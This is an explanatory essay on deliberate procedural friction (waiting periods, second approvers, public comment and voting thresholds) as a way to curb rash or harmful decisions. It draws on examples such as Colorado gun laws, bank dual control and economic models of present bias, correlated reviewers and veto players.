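# Deliberate procedural friction in institutions as a safety mechanism

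## What procedural friction is and what it is supposed to do

Procedural friction is a step in a procedure that makes an action slower, more burdensome or dependent on someone else's consent. Some of it is accidental, caused by understaffed offices and old forms, but much of it is deliberate. Legislatures make people wait before they can divorce or collect a gun, banks have a second employee approve large payments, and many constitutions require two chambers to pass a bill before it becomes law. The people who design such steps expect some actions to be mistaken or dishonest, and they hope that adding delay or involving more people will stop more of the bad actions than of the good ones. Whether it does is an empirical question that is hard to settle.

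The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 23-1219* (2023) bars sellers from handing over a firearm until three days after a licensed dealer has started the buyer's background check. The legislators' stated aim was to prevent impulsive violence, including suicide and homicide. A seller who delivers early faces a $500 fine for a first offence. Opponents have challenged the law in federal court, and Karlik's *Federal judge hears arguments about Colorado's 3-day gun purchase waiting period* (2026) reported on the hearing that August.

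A bank transfer may need a second person's approval. Transfers over Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's service for large and urgent payments, are immediate and final. Examiners who use *Wire Transfers* (2025), from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, check that different employees enter and approve payment orders, and that nobody who may send wires has two sets of credentials, which would let one person do both. Business customers can adopt a similar rule for their own accounts. According to *Dual Approval*, a product guide from First Citizens bank, a company that wants two approvers for every payment must turn off, for every user, both automatic approval and the right to approve one's own payments; any user it misses can still pay alone.

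The procedural friction a US federal agency faces in issuing a binding regulation is mostly work. The rulemaking section of the *Administrative Procedure Act* normally requires the agency to publish the proposal or a description of the issues, invite written comments, consider them, and attach to the final rule a concise statement of its basis and purpose.

### Three kinds of friction

Clock-time friction is a fixed period that must pass before an action takes effect, however little work it involves. The Colorado buyer has to wait three days but doesn't have to do anything during them. Effort-cost friction is work that someone must do before acting, such as filling in forms, running analyses or writing out reasons. The agency's notice and statement are examples. Independent-party friction is a requirement that someone other than the initiator judge the matter separately and consent. The bank's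 approver provides this only if they actually review the request.

Waiting periods, paperwork and second signatures deserve separate names because different things weaken them. Better software doesn't shorten a buyer's three-day wait, but a form that once took a day of staff time is a much smaller obstacle when an AI system can fill it in within a minute. A second signature loses its value when the second signer just copies the first.

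Real procedures usually combine more than one kind of friction. The Colorado wait ends three days after the check begins or when the state's bureau of investigation approves the transfer, whichever comes later, so a buyer may be waiting for time to pass or for an official to act. Banks combine second approvers with call-backs to the customer, which take effort, and with limits on the hours at which staff may enter orders. Rulemaking combines the work of drafting rules and answering comments with a 30-day wait between publication and effect. Its treatment of outsiders is harder to classify, because commenters can object but cannot stop the agency from going ahead once it has considered their comments. Vermeule (2011), in *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, an essay on lawmaking bodies, similarly distinguishes advisory opinions from binding ones. An adviser can only persuade, while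 the holder of a binding vote can stop the action for good or bad reasons.

### What friction is for

The most familiar target is the rash decision, meaning one that its maker would reverse once a passing state has faded or after considering readily available information. In a book chapter, Vermeule describes a long-standing worry among constitution-makers that lawmakers will make hasty or ill-considered decisions under the influence of passion or prejudice. A decision can be fast or harmful without being rash. A paramedic decides in seconds and would decide the same way the next morning. An embezzler may plan for months and regret nothing, so any friction that stops embezzlers must work some other way than by giving them time to think. With a legislature, it is not obvious who the "maker" is. Some constitutions require two successive sessions to pass an amendment, sometimes with an election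 in between, so different people may cast the second vote.

Procedural friction can serve four purposes: letting a temporary state of mind pass, giving people time to find information, catching errors or abuse through a second review, and letting affected people object before the action happens.

Elster (2007) argues in *Explaining Social Behavior* that emotions tend to fade quickly, so any obstacle to acting at once could be an effective way to keep people from acting on them. He adds that people rarely impose such delays on themselves, perhaps because they lack the means, so institutions could impose them instead. Nothing in particular has to happen during the wait. Vermeule retells a Roman story about a woman whom Philip of Macedon condemned while drunk. She appealed to Philip sober, and he reached a more just verdict after considering the same case more carefully. But Vermeule also defends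 acting on a heated first thought, because emotion helps overcome inertia and cool deliberation can drag on as if indecision did no harm. If that is right, a wait can weaken the resolve behind a good decision as well as a bad one.

Buying time for information is different, because the delay helps only if something arrives in the meantime or somebody goes looking. Allensworth, in *Delay and Its Benefits for Judicial Rulemaking Under Scientific Uncertainty*, argues that the US Supreme Court uses delay this way. It declines to change a rule when new scientific arguments first appear, and later changes the rule because of those same arguments. Fagan and Khan, who study the timing of legal rules, summarise a 2004 model by Parisi and colleagues in which lawmakers put off a rule to the extent that four things hold:

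- they cannot recover what they spend on making the law;
- the legal environment is becoming more certain;
- the rule will be worth more later than now;
- its immediate and short-term benefits are small.

Emergency measures, whose immediate benefits are large, fit this badly.

A second person's check can reduce both fraud and human error, the two risks that the bank Baker Boyer names when it explains dual control to business customers. The second person may notice a wrong account number, and a thief would have to deceive or recruit a colleague. The second checker need not be better than the first. Vermeule explains that two estimates of the same quantity tend to have a smaller error on average than one, because random mistakes partly cancel out. That benefit shrinks when both checkers tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Doctors with the same training share blind spots, and a reviewer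 short of time may follow the first opinion. To reduce copying, Vermeule suggests either showing the second reviewer all the information the first one had or hiding the first opinion. The US government's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president on law, has an unwritten norm with a similar purpose, in which one deputy drafts an opinion and another with no earlier involvement reviews it.

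When affected people can object, the friction serves somebody other than the decision maker. A commenter on a draft regulation may know a fact that the agency missed, but may also just stand to lose from the rule. Vermeule's essay covers only the first kind of contribution, judgments that can be right or wrong, and sets conflicts of interest aside. Posner and Gersen (2007) address more of these conflicts in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*. They argue that limits on when laws may pass or take effect reduce agency problems, in which representatives pursue their own ends instead of the public's. Friction may also increase legitimacy, since citizens have more reason to trust a policy when bodies with opposing biases have agreed on it. But Vermeule warns that if the two bodies disagree, the outcome may look less legitimate than if only one of them had considered it.

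Each kind of friction can do only some jobs. A delay alone can let anger fade, but catching a wrong account number requires a person or a system to check it. A 30-day wait gives people a chance to object only if they know about it.

### The two errors

Every such device trades the risk of letting a bad action through against the risk of blocking or delaying a good one. Where an action needs everyone's consent, each added approver gives both bad and good proposals another chance to fail. Vermeule observes that procedures usually resolve disagreement in favour of inaction, though this isn't logically necessary. For example, when hundreds of people injured in one accident can each sue the same defendant separately, every new court gives the claim another chance to succeed. A finding of liability somewhere becomes almost inevitable unless the plaintiffs join in one class action.

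Whether a check is worth its cost depends heavily on the share of bad actions. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 1,000 payments are fraudulent, that each would lose $20,000, and that a second approver catches 3 of the 5. The check saves $60,000 but also applies to the 995 honest payments, so it is worthwhile only if staff time, delay and wrongful refusals together cost less than about $60 per honest payment. If only 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the approver catches the same proportion, the limit falls to about $12. Waiting periods involve the same trade-off. Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, points out that they leave people free to choose but burden those who have already thought the matter through just as much as those who have not.

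Inaction can also be the worst choice available. Vermeule quotes Samuel Johnson, who said that a patient whose two physicians disagree is not to "lie down, and die between them". Lawmakers often include exceptions for this reason. A US agency may skip notice and comment if it finds good cause to think them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and explains why in the rule. It may also drop the 30-day wait for a rule that relieves a restriction. Colorado exempts soldiers who are about to deploy abroad and want to sell a gun to a family member. Each exception lets some good actions avoid the usual procedure, but it may let some bad ones avoid it too.

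How the two errors compare depends heavily on whether the action can be undone. Nobody can reverse a suicide, and a bank that has sent money over Fedwire has no right to call it back, so a check has to come before the act to be of much use. When an action is easy to undo, the law can allow it and correct it afterwards. A cooling-off right, for example, lets one party withdraw from a contract without penalty for a period after agreeing to it. Legislatures also choose between checking first and correcting later. A two-enactment rule and a sunset clause both require a second vote for a law to last, but the two-enactment rule keeps the law from taking effect until that vote, while the sunset clause lets it take effect at once and lapse unless renewed.

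Delay can also do irreversible harm, as with Johnson's patient or a house sale that collapses because the money came a day late. Many actions are only partly reversible. An agency can repeal a regulation, but a firm that rebuilt its factory to comply does not get the money back. Friction is easiest to justify when the act is final and the harm from waiting is small or recoverable.

### Why a fall in numbers is hard to read

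When an institution adds a step and fewer people then act, the drop alone does not show that the step prevented mistakes. A newer Colorado law, for example, adds effort by requiring a safety course and an exam before people may buy semiautomatic guns with detachable magazines. *Over 500 people completed Colorado's new safety course for semiautomatic guns* (News From The States, 2026) reports, from a court filing, that around 500 people finished the course in the law's first month. If sales of these guns turn out to have fallen, that figure would be consistent with several explanations. Some would-be buyers may have had second thoughts. Others may want the gun as much as ever but have decided that the course is not worth the trouble, which is deterrence. Others may have bought earlier, or elsewhere, or chosen a model the law does not cover, which is displacement. The rest may have been obstructed.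 Opponents allege in a court motion, covered by The New York Sun in *Second Amendment Advocates Say Bungled Rollout of Colorado Gun Law*, that the process made purchases impossible in parts of the state.

When friction reduces the number of people who act, only the reduction due to second thoughts is, by definition, a reduction in rash decisions. Deterrence is welcome when it keeps a thief from trying, but much less so when it wears out someone with a good claim to a benefit. Unjustified friction of this kind is called sludge. Counts can also make useful friction look worthless. If a two-approver rule deters every dishonest clerk, it will never catch one and will look like a waste of time. A waiting period may also lead people to choose better without changing how many of them act.

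Someone also has to decide what counts as a mistake. Grossmann asked a representative sample of Americans to make rules for another person in a game with 25 boxes. Each box the player opens earns $20, but one hidden box wipes out all the earnings. The rule-makers could cap the number of boxes, and one group could also impose a day's wait. They expected players who had a day to think to open fewer boxes on average and so come slightly closer to the rule-makers' own ideal. The wait did not make them more lenient with the cap. A player who opens 12 boxes earns $124.80 on average and one who opens 5 earns $80, so whether opening fewer is wiser depends on how much the player dislikes risk. Grossmann's data on rule-makers concern their beliefs and cannot show whether waiting improves anyone's choice. They do suggest that a legislature that wants less of something could easily mistake any fall in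 it for better judgment.

A mathematical model can show under what conditions friction would reduce mistakes, but not whether those conditions exist in practice. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign the wait or the second approver and can later ask people whether they stand by their choices. This is the closest researchers come to observing people reconsider, though the stakes are often modest and the delays short.

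Natural experiments compare places that changed a law with places that did not. The stakes are real, and researchers can count deaths instead of purchases, as did the study of waiting periods that the Colorado General Assembly cited, but the totals rarely show why people held back. Operating records, such as a bank's log of stopped payments, show individual cases in detail, but they omit the people whom the rule deterred and cannot show what would have happened at the same bank without the rule. Nobody can run a trial of the largest and rarest decisions, such as amending a constitution or going to war, so researchers often have only historical comparison. Because the cases are few and differ in many ways at once, a comparison can more easily make an explanation plausible than measure the size of an effect.

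## Why waiting can change one person's decision

A person may change their decision during a waiting period even if no new information arrives and nobody else reviews the request. Researchers have two main explanations. One is that passing states, such as anger or hunger, push people into acts they would not choose once the state has gone. The other is present bias, the extra weight that people give to whatever happens immediately. A waiting rule designed for one of these problems can be useless against the other, because an angry person needs time to cool down, while a present-biased person may be calm but needs to choose before the temptation is immediately available.

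### States that fade

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, groups hunger, pain, drug craving, sexual desire, moods and emotions as "visceral factors". Each feels pleasant or, more often, unpleasant, and makes some actions more attractive, as anger does with aggression. These states change much faster than tastes do. Mild ones can guide people sensibly, as when someone slightly sleepy leaves work early, but stronger ones crowd out other goals, and people may do things they know are against their interests. Loewenstein offers these claims as tentative propositions. He notes that car dealers and con artists insist on immediate action, presumably because they know the customer's excitement will fade. This is weak evidence, since sellers may also hurry customers to stop them from comparing prices.

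In a made-up example, a person acts on any urge stronger than 3, and an urge starts at 8 and halves every day. It drops below 3 after about 1.4 days, so a three-day wait outlasts it. A steady motive of strength 5 stays above 3, so the person would still act on it after any wait. Doubling the urge's starting strength to 16 adds only one day to the wait needed, but if the urge of 8 halves every week instead, the wait has to last almost ten days. Whoever sets the length therefore needs to know how quickly the urge fades, more than how strong it is.

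Even if states fade by themselves, people may not choose to wait. Elster suggested that they may lack the means to make themselves wait. Loewenstein's work suggests that they may also not see the need, because of the hot-cold empathy gap, the tendency to misjudge how one will feel or choose in a different emotional or bodily state. An angry person doesn't expect to feel differently tomorrow, so they see no point in waiting, and a calm person takes no precautions because they underestimate how anger will feel.

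Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, measured the gap by offering 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered in a week. The employees chose between fruit and unhealthy options such as chocolate bars and crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry. The researchers varied the delivery time in the same way and told people when to expect the snack. When they returned a week later, they let everyone choose again. The last column of the table is calculated from the switching rates they report.

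| Time of first choice | Time of delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Took an unhealthy snack on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 39 of 50 | about 46 of 50 |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 27 of 50 | about 44 of 50 |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 22 of 50 | about 41 of 50 |
| Not hungry | Not hungry | 13 of 50 | about 35 of 50 |

Among people choosing a snack to eat after lunch a week later, 22 of the 50 who chose while hungry picked something unhealthy, compared with 13 of the 50 who chose after eating. Hunger that afternoon affected the choice even though it had no bearing on what they would want a week later. People who had just eaten made the opposite mistake and allowed too little for future hunger. The researchers inferred hunger from the time of day, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. Choosing a free snack is also very different from deciding to divorce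 or buy a gun.

Time alone did not improve these choices, as the last column shows. About 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit switched to an unhealthy snack on the day, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. The hot-cold gap cannot fully explain this, because most people who had chosen fruit switched even when they made both choices right after lunch. A rule that made these employees order a snack and then confirm the order a week later would have led to more unhealthy choices.

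### Present bias

Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switching to the immediacy of the second choice. Economists usually describe this kind of preference with the beta-delta model, which Phelps and Pollak devised to study how one generation cares about the next. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to conflicts between one person's present and future selves:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

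U is the value a person places today on a course of action. The terms u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on are the pleasure or displeasure it brings today, one period from now, two periods from now and so on. Delta (δ) is the ordinary discount for time, a number between 0 and 1 that applies once for every period of delay. Beta (β) is a further discount that applies equally to everything that happens later. A person with a beta of 1 has no present bias, and the bias gets stronger as beta falls.

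A person with a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 1 is considering an act that brings a benefit of 10 at once and a cost of 12 one period later. Acting now is worth 10 − (0.7 × 12) = 10 − 8.4 = 1.6, so the person acts. If a rule instead makes them order today for the next period, both the benefit and the cost lie in the future. The order is worth (0.7 × 10) − (0.7 × 12) = 7 − 8.4 = −1.4, so the person does not order. The decision changes because beta now reduces the benefit as well as the cost, not because the person has calmed down or learned anything.

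If the rule lets the person decide again at the end of the wait, and the benefit is available immediately, the sum is again 1.6 and the temptation returns. With these numbers, present bias changes the decision only when the benefit is between 8.4 and 12. Above 12, the person acts with or without a wait, and below 8.4, the person refuses either way.

In *Present Bias* (2015), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin use a calculation to show why delta alone is a poor explanation for noticeable impatience from one day to the next. Someone who cared just 1% more about today than tomorrow, and discounted every later day at the same rate, would give a day one year away only 0.99³⁶⁵ of today's weight, or about 2.6%. Hardly anyone cares that little about next year, so such impatience suggests that people give the present special weight. The essay also warns that the bias concerns when people feel pleasure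 or effort, not when money changes hands. By that logic, delaying delivery of a tempting purchase should help, but delaying the bill should not.

In Laibson's model, people can impose a waiting period on themselves by putting savings into an asset whose sale they must start one period before they receive the cash. They value this restriction because they foresee that they would be tempted to spend the money right away, and the delay prevents it. Laibson argues that financial innovation may have left people worse off by making such assets easier to turn into cash.

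### Two designs

People who act in a passing state such as anger need a chance to withdraw after the wait, because if their request were binding from the start, the delay would only postpone the damage. People with present bias need to choose in advance, since a delay achieves nothing if they can decide again with the goods in front of them. A cooling-off right can help people who bought in a passing state, provided that the purchase is reversible, but it doesn't remove the immediate reward at the moment of choice.

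One rule can partly serve both groups. It would require a request in advance, let the person cancel freely during the wait, and restart the wait for anyone who cancels and then changes their mind. The angry person could cancel once calm, and the present-biased person in the example would never make the request. But a person who wrongly expects to resist later may file the request just to keep the option open, and then give in when the wait ends.

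How long the wait should be also depends on the cause. In the beta-delta model, a delay works as soon as it moves the reward out of the present, and extra days don't add to that effect. If "now" means the next hour, a few hours may be enough. If the cause is a passing emotion, the length of the wait should depend on how quickly the emotion fades.

The two causes are hard to tell apart in real behaviour. Loewenstein cites a study by Christensen-Szalanski, who asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority said they would rather avoid it, but most changed their minds after labour began. Loewenstein argues that if discounting were responsible, some of the women would have changed their minds earlier, as the birth approached, and none did. That is a fair objection to models in which impatience builds gradually. But the beta-delta model puts all the extra weight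 on the present moment, so it also predicts a reversal only when the pain starts.

His better evidence concerns sights and smells rather than time. Cookie shops blow the smell of baking into shopping malls, and the smell tempts passers-by even though it doesn't make the cookies available any sooner. In experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, children could earn a better treat by waiting for an adult to return. Waiting was harder with either treat in front of them, even the better one, but easier with a photograph of the treats. If visceral factors explain this, where people spend a waiting period matters as well as how long it lasts, so three days at home might affect a buyer differently from three days of calls from the salesman.

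### Procrastination

Present bias also makes people put off unpleasant tasks. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, compare seven hours of dull work on 1 April with eight hours on 15 April. In February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours. With a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 1, the two options feel like 4.9 and 5.6 hours of work at that point. On 1 April, the seven hours count in full while the eight still feel like 5.6, so the person puts the work off.

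People may put off a task that a rule asks them to do during or after a wait. Suppose a buyer can escape a bad contract by writing a letter, which takes 3 units of effort and saves 4 units later, and the buyer gives anything after today only 0.7 of its full weight. Writing the letter today is worth (0.7 × 4) − 3 = −0.2, while writing it tomorrow looks worth 0.7 × (4 − 3) = 0.7. The buyer plans to write tomorrow, thinks the same the next day, and still hasn't written when the right expires. A cooling-off right that takes effort to use may therefore fail the impulsive people it is meant for. The same small burden could help them if it came at the start of the process, before they have the tempting item.

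O'Donoghue and Rabin show that the effect of foreseeing one's own weakness depends on whether the cost or the reward comes first. When the cost is immediate, people who foresee their weakness procrastinate less than those who believe they will do better tomorrow. When the reward is immediate, foresight can make people give in sooner. Those who expect to give in near the end see less point in holding out, so they give in a little earlier, and expecting that makes them give in earlier still. If people can skip the rest of a long wait on any day, this reasoning could lead them to end it early.

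### Who pays for the wait

A legislature that imposes a delay on everyone needs a reason to burden people who would not have acted rashly. *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) proposed a test called asymmetric paternalism, under which a rule should do a lot of good for people who make mistakes and little or no harm to people who don't. Waiting periods can pass this test. A patient buyer with a delta of 1, who gets a benefit of 13 for a cost of 12, gains 1 whether delivery comes now or next period. Buyers who plan ahead can also start the waiting period early and lose almost nothing.

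In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, Rizzo and Whitman (2009) reply that policymakers do not know enough to apply such tests. Policymakers would need to know what people truly prefer, how large each bias is, how biases interact, and how much this varies from person to person. They would also need to know how people already control themselves and whether a rule would lead them to stop. Rizzo and Whitman note that some people regret having been too far-sighted, which a theory of present bias leaves out.

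Their objection has more force against some waiting rules than others. When the aim is to let anger fade, the legislature needs some idea of how long anger lasts, but the person still makes the final choice once calm. When the aim is to counter present bias, the rule has to favour the choice made in advance over the one the person would make on the spot. O'Donoghue and Rabin defend this by judging welfare from a long-run perspective, as if beta were 1, but they acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a criterion. From the long-run perspective, the act in the worked example is a mistake because its cost of 12 exceeds its benefit of 10, though a person who sincerely values spontaneity might disagree.

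### When a wait does nothing, or does harm

Waiting does not change a settled intention under either explanation. The delay holds up a sound plan for no benefit, and a person with a malicious plan comes back later.

In an emergency, acting becomes less useful the longer a person waits, and strong feelings may be a good guide. Loewenstein stresses that visceral factors usually serve people well. Pain warns of injury, so parents of children who cannot feel it have to watch them constantly. Someone who runs out of a burning building in fear has made a fast, emotional and correct decision. Extreme fear can also cause panic or paralysis, but a compulsory pause would not help with either in a fire.

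Some states, such as hunger, thirst and lack of sleep, get stronger until the person eats, drinks or sleeps. If an urge of strength 2 grows by half each day, it reaches the threshold of 3 after one day, so a wait produces the act it was supposed to prevent. Loewenstein reports that lawyers taking depositions save the damaging questions until the witness is tired, and suggests that all-night labour talks produce concessions partly because a deal lets everyone go to bed. An urge can also return after fading. In animals, expecting an imminent reward can set off something like appetite, so the last hours before the person collects the reward may be riskier than the middle of the wait.

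Good resolutions can also fade. In Loewenstein's account, recovering addicts stay off the drug while they remember how miserable it made them, but the memory weakens the longer they stay off it. By the same reasoning, someone who asks for treatment when they feel worst may no longer want it when a place opens up a month later.

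## Models of requiring more than one consent

A consent requirement lets someone else stop a person who wants to act, whereas a waiting period helps only if that person reconsiders. Economists and political scientists have modelled what happens as more people have to agree. Some models concern mistakes among people who want the same outcome, and others concern people who want different outcomes.

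### A second hurdle or a second chance

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compare ways of organising reviewers who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, but are more likely to approve a good project than a bad one. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a "polyarchy", one approval is enough, even if other reviewers reject the project.

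Suppose each reviewer passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If two reviewers must both approve, good projects pass with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and bad ones with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The table covers some other rules.

| Approvals needed | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% |
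| Both of two | 64% | 9% |
| Any two of three | 89.6% | 21.6% |
| All three | 51.2% | 2.7% |

Compared with a single reviewer, requiring both stops 21 more of every 100 bad projects and 16 more of every 100 good ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the mix of projects. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, describe the mix with a ratio:

L = (share of bad projects × loss from each) ÷ (share of good projects × gain from each)

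At L = 1, accepting everything would break even. In this example, requiring a second approval is worthwhile only if 0.21 × L is more than 0.16, which means L must be above about 0.76. Below that, it is better to let either reviewer approve a project alone. A third required approval is worthwhile only if L is above about 2, and a fourth only if L is above 5.4. If 1 project in 100 is bad but does 1,000 times as much harm as a good one does good, L is about 10, and requiring four approvals is justified even though it blocks 59% of the good projects. These figures leave out the reviewers' time.

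Requiring approval from any two of three reviewers leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds than relying on one reviewer. It also works better than requiring approval from both of two reviewers, unless L is above about 2. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of approvals to require rises as the mix of projects gets worse. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, explains the best rule as the smallest number of approvals at which a project is worth accepting, given the information in the votes. In the example, two reviewers split over 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones, so a split vote is a reason to refuse when L is 1.

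Sah is especially worried about unfamiliar ideas, which reviewers may be very likely to reject even when they are excellent. Two economics journals rejected Black and Scholes's paper on pricing derivatives, which became a landmark after one of them reversed its decision. If publication had required approval from both journals, the paper might never have appeared.

Reviewing projects in sequence saves work but usually takes longer than reviewing them simultaneously, so a consent rule can cause a delay that nobody intended. If half the projects are good, a second reviewer who sees only what the first has passed looks at 55 of every 100 projects instead of all 100.

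### Checkers who make the same mistakes

The multiplication in the table is valid only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of faults. If they are independent, both miss 1%. If their errors are correlated, the chance that both miss a fault is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each checker's chance of missing a fault and ρ (rho) is the correlation, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the pair miss 0.01 + (0.2 × 0.09) = 0.028, or 2.8% of faults, almost three times as many as independent checkers. When one checker has missed a fault, the other now misses it 28% of the time instead of 10%.

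Correlation between checkers' errors matters most when the checkers, whether clerks or AI models, are very careful. Two people who each miss 1 fault in 1,000 would both miss 1 in a million if their errors were independent, but about 200 in a million if the correlation were 0.2. At that correlation, a second check can never cut missed faults to less than a fifth of what one checker misses. Adding more checkers may not help much either. If the correlation arises because all checkers respond identically to a fifth of faults and independently to the rest, three checkers who each miss 10% of faults will all miss 2.1%, and no number of checkers can get below 2%.

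Correlated reviewers also block fewer good projects. With a correlation of 0.2, the two reviewers in the earlier example pass 13.2% of bad projects instead of 9%, and 67.2% of good ones instead of 64%. For both kinds of project, adding the second reviewer has 80% of the effect of adding an independent one. This may matter little to an institution concerned with its average results, but one trying to prevent a single disaster should look at how many bad projects still pass.

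The correlation is hard to measure. Engineers who estimate human error in nuclear plants use an equivalent formula from the 1983 handbook for a method called THERP. Its standard values are 5%, 14.3% and 50% for low, moderate and high dependence between two actions. For checkers who each miss 10%, these would give joint miss rates of about 1.5%, 2.3% and 5.5%. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that engineers have used the standard values unchanged for more than four decades, although the values have no documented technical basis. In a preliminary analysis of students operating a simulated reactor, their estimates of dependence for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on 12 to 16 students and only one or two cases in which both actions failed. The same student also performed both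 actions, so the results provide little evidence about how alike two different people's errors are.

*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) covers another method for estimating errors in nuclear plants. It traces dependence between major actions to a shared mistaken picture of the situation. An operator who understands what is happening but presses the wrong button is no more likely to get the next action wrong, whereas one who has misdiagnosed the problem will probably keep making errors until new information corrects the diagnosis. A different crew or a long gap does not guarantee independence, because an organisation's culture can pass the same assumption on to everyone. By this reasoning, a second signature should catch a mistyped account number more reliably than a false story that both signers believe. To catch the false story, the second signer needs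 a fact that the first did not have, such as one learned by calling the supposed recipient.

### Relying on the other checker

So far, each checker has worked as hard in a pair as alone. But careful checking achieves less when a partner will catch most faults anyway. Suppose each checker loses 100 points when a fault gets through, and careful work cuts a checker's miss rate from 50% to 10% but takes extra effort equivalent to 10 points for every fault present. A lone checker gains 0.4 × 100 = 40 points per fault by taking care, which is more than the effort of 10. With a careful partner, taking care helps only with the 10% of faults the partner misses, so the gain falls to 0.1 × 40 = 4 points and the checker stops taking care.

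If one checker is careful and the other careless, the pair misses 5% of faults, which is far worse than the 1% they would miss if both were careful but still better than one careful person working alone. If both are careless because each wrongly assumes the other is careful, they miss 25%, more than one careful checker would. Correlated errors make it easier for a pair to do worse than one careful checker. With independent errors, two people do no better than one careful checker once each misses about 32% of faults, and with a correlation of 0.2 this happens at 25%.

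Sah's work suggests that some relaxation is sensible, since a reviewer whose approval leads to another review should typically set a lower bar than one whose approval is final. The danger is that each reviewer relaxes by more than the other makes up for.

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argues that adding guards at nuclear facilities may make them less secure, partly because guards may slacken when they expect others to do the work. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that this shows only that planners need to think carefully about the size of a guard force, not that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes a similar problem in university bureaucracy, where several rounds of review occasionally produced a worse result than one would have. This is one person's recollection, but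 it fits the model, in which a second check usually helps less than promised and only occasionally does harm.

### Choosing a voting threshold

Voters and legislators often want different things, so a consent rule also has to protect them from one another. In "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) ask how many members of a group a person would require to agree before the group acts, if the person didn't know who would make up the deciding group in any later vote. They divide the costs of a rule into two kinds.

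External costs are the losses a person bears from other people's decisions. If any resident could order street repairs at the town's expense, each would order too many, because they would enjoy the whole benefit and pay only part of the bill. These costs fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity, because anyone can block a decision that would hurt them.

Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the threshold. When a proposal needs only a few supporters, the others can replace anyone who demands too much. When nearly everyone must agree, they can't, so people can gain by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock also count the value of bargains that people never reach as a decision cost, and suggest that in a large group the cost of unanimity might approach infinity.

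The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs. Suppose, for example, that x is the share of the group that must agree, external costs are 100(1 − x) and decision costs are 75x². The total is 68.75 at one half, 66.7 at two thirds and 75 at unanimity, and it is lowest at two thirds. If the group's decisions could do twice as much damage, making external costs 200(1 − x), the total would be 100 at two thirds but still 75 at unanimity, which would now be the best rule. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's view that people would insist on something close to unanimity for decisions that might take away their property, but not for everything a government does. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they call decision costs the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity.

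People can still suffer when external costs in this sense are zero. If every resident must agree to a limit on factory smoke, the factory's owner can refuse, and the smoke keeps dirtying the neighbours' laundry. Buchanan and Tullock accept this in *The Rule of Unanimity*, where they treat the failure to take helpful collective action as a cost in itself. That cost is easier to overlook than a tax bill, but anyone who uses the curves to choose a rule has to estimate it.

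### Veto players on a line

The cost curves treat members as interchangeable, but in politics it matters who has to agree. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo. Examples include a president with a veto and a chamber of parliament that decides by majority vote.

A policy, such as how much surveillance the police may carry out, can be modelled as a point on a line from 0 to 1, with each veto player preferring whatever is closest to their own ideal point. If two veto players have ideal points at 0.3 and 0.7, no policy between them can change, because moving it closer to one player moves it further from the other.

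A status quo at 0.2 can change because both players want it to be higher. The player at 0.3 accepts anything closer to 0.3 than the status quo is, which means any point between 0.2 and 0.4. The player at 0.7 would also accept much higher points, but only points between 0.2 and 0.4 satisfy both. Political scientists call this set of acceptable replacements the winset, and *Veto players in presidential regimes* links a larger winset to a greater probability of change. The policy's final position within the range depends on who makes the proposal and how the others bargain.

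A third veto player at 0.9 widens the frozen range to 0.3 through 0.9. A policy at 0.8, which the original two would have moved down, now stays where it is. A third player at 0.5 changes nothing, because any move that both outer players accept also brings the policy closer to 0.5. On a line, the number of vetoes matters less than the distance between the players furthest apart. A second chamber controlled by the same disciplined party may therefore make policy no harder to change, even though it adds a required vote.

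Ganghof (2003) calls the basic insight of veto player theory common sense. He lists several problems for researchers who apply it, including how to distinguish real veto players from others who may have influence. For example, a party leader may be able to block a bill without formal power to do so. The model predicts how hard it is to change a policy, but it doesn't show that the existing policy is good.

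### Two chambers and the status quo

According to *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition* (2020), people have traditionally defended second chambers as a way to improve legislation through review, check concentrated power and protect minorities. The political scientist William Riker offered a more specific defence, arguing that two chambers cause delay mainly when there is no stable majority, which is when delay is most useful.

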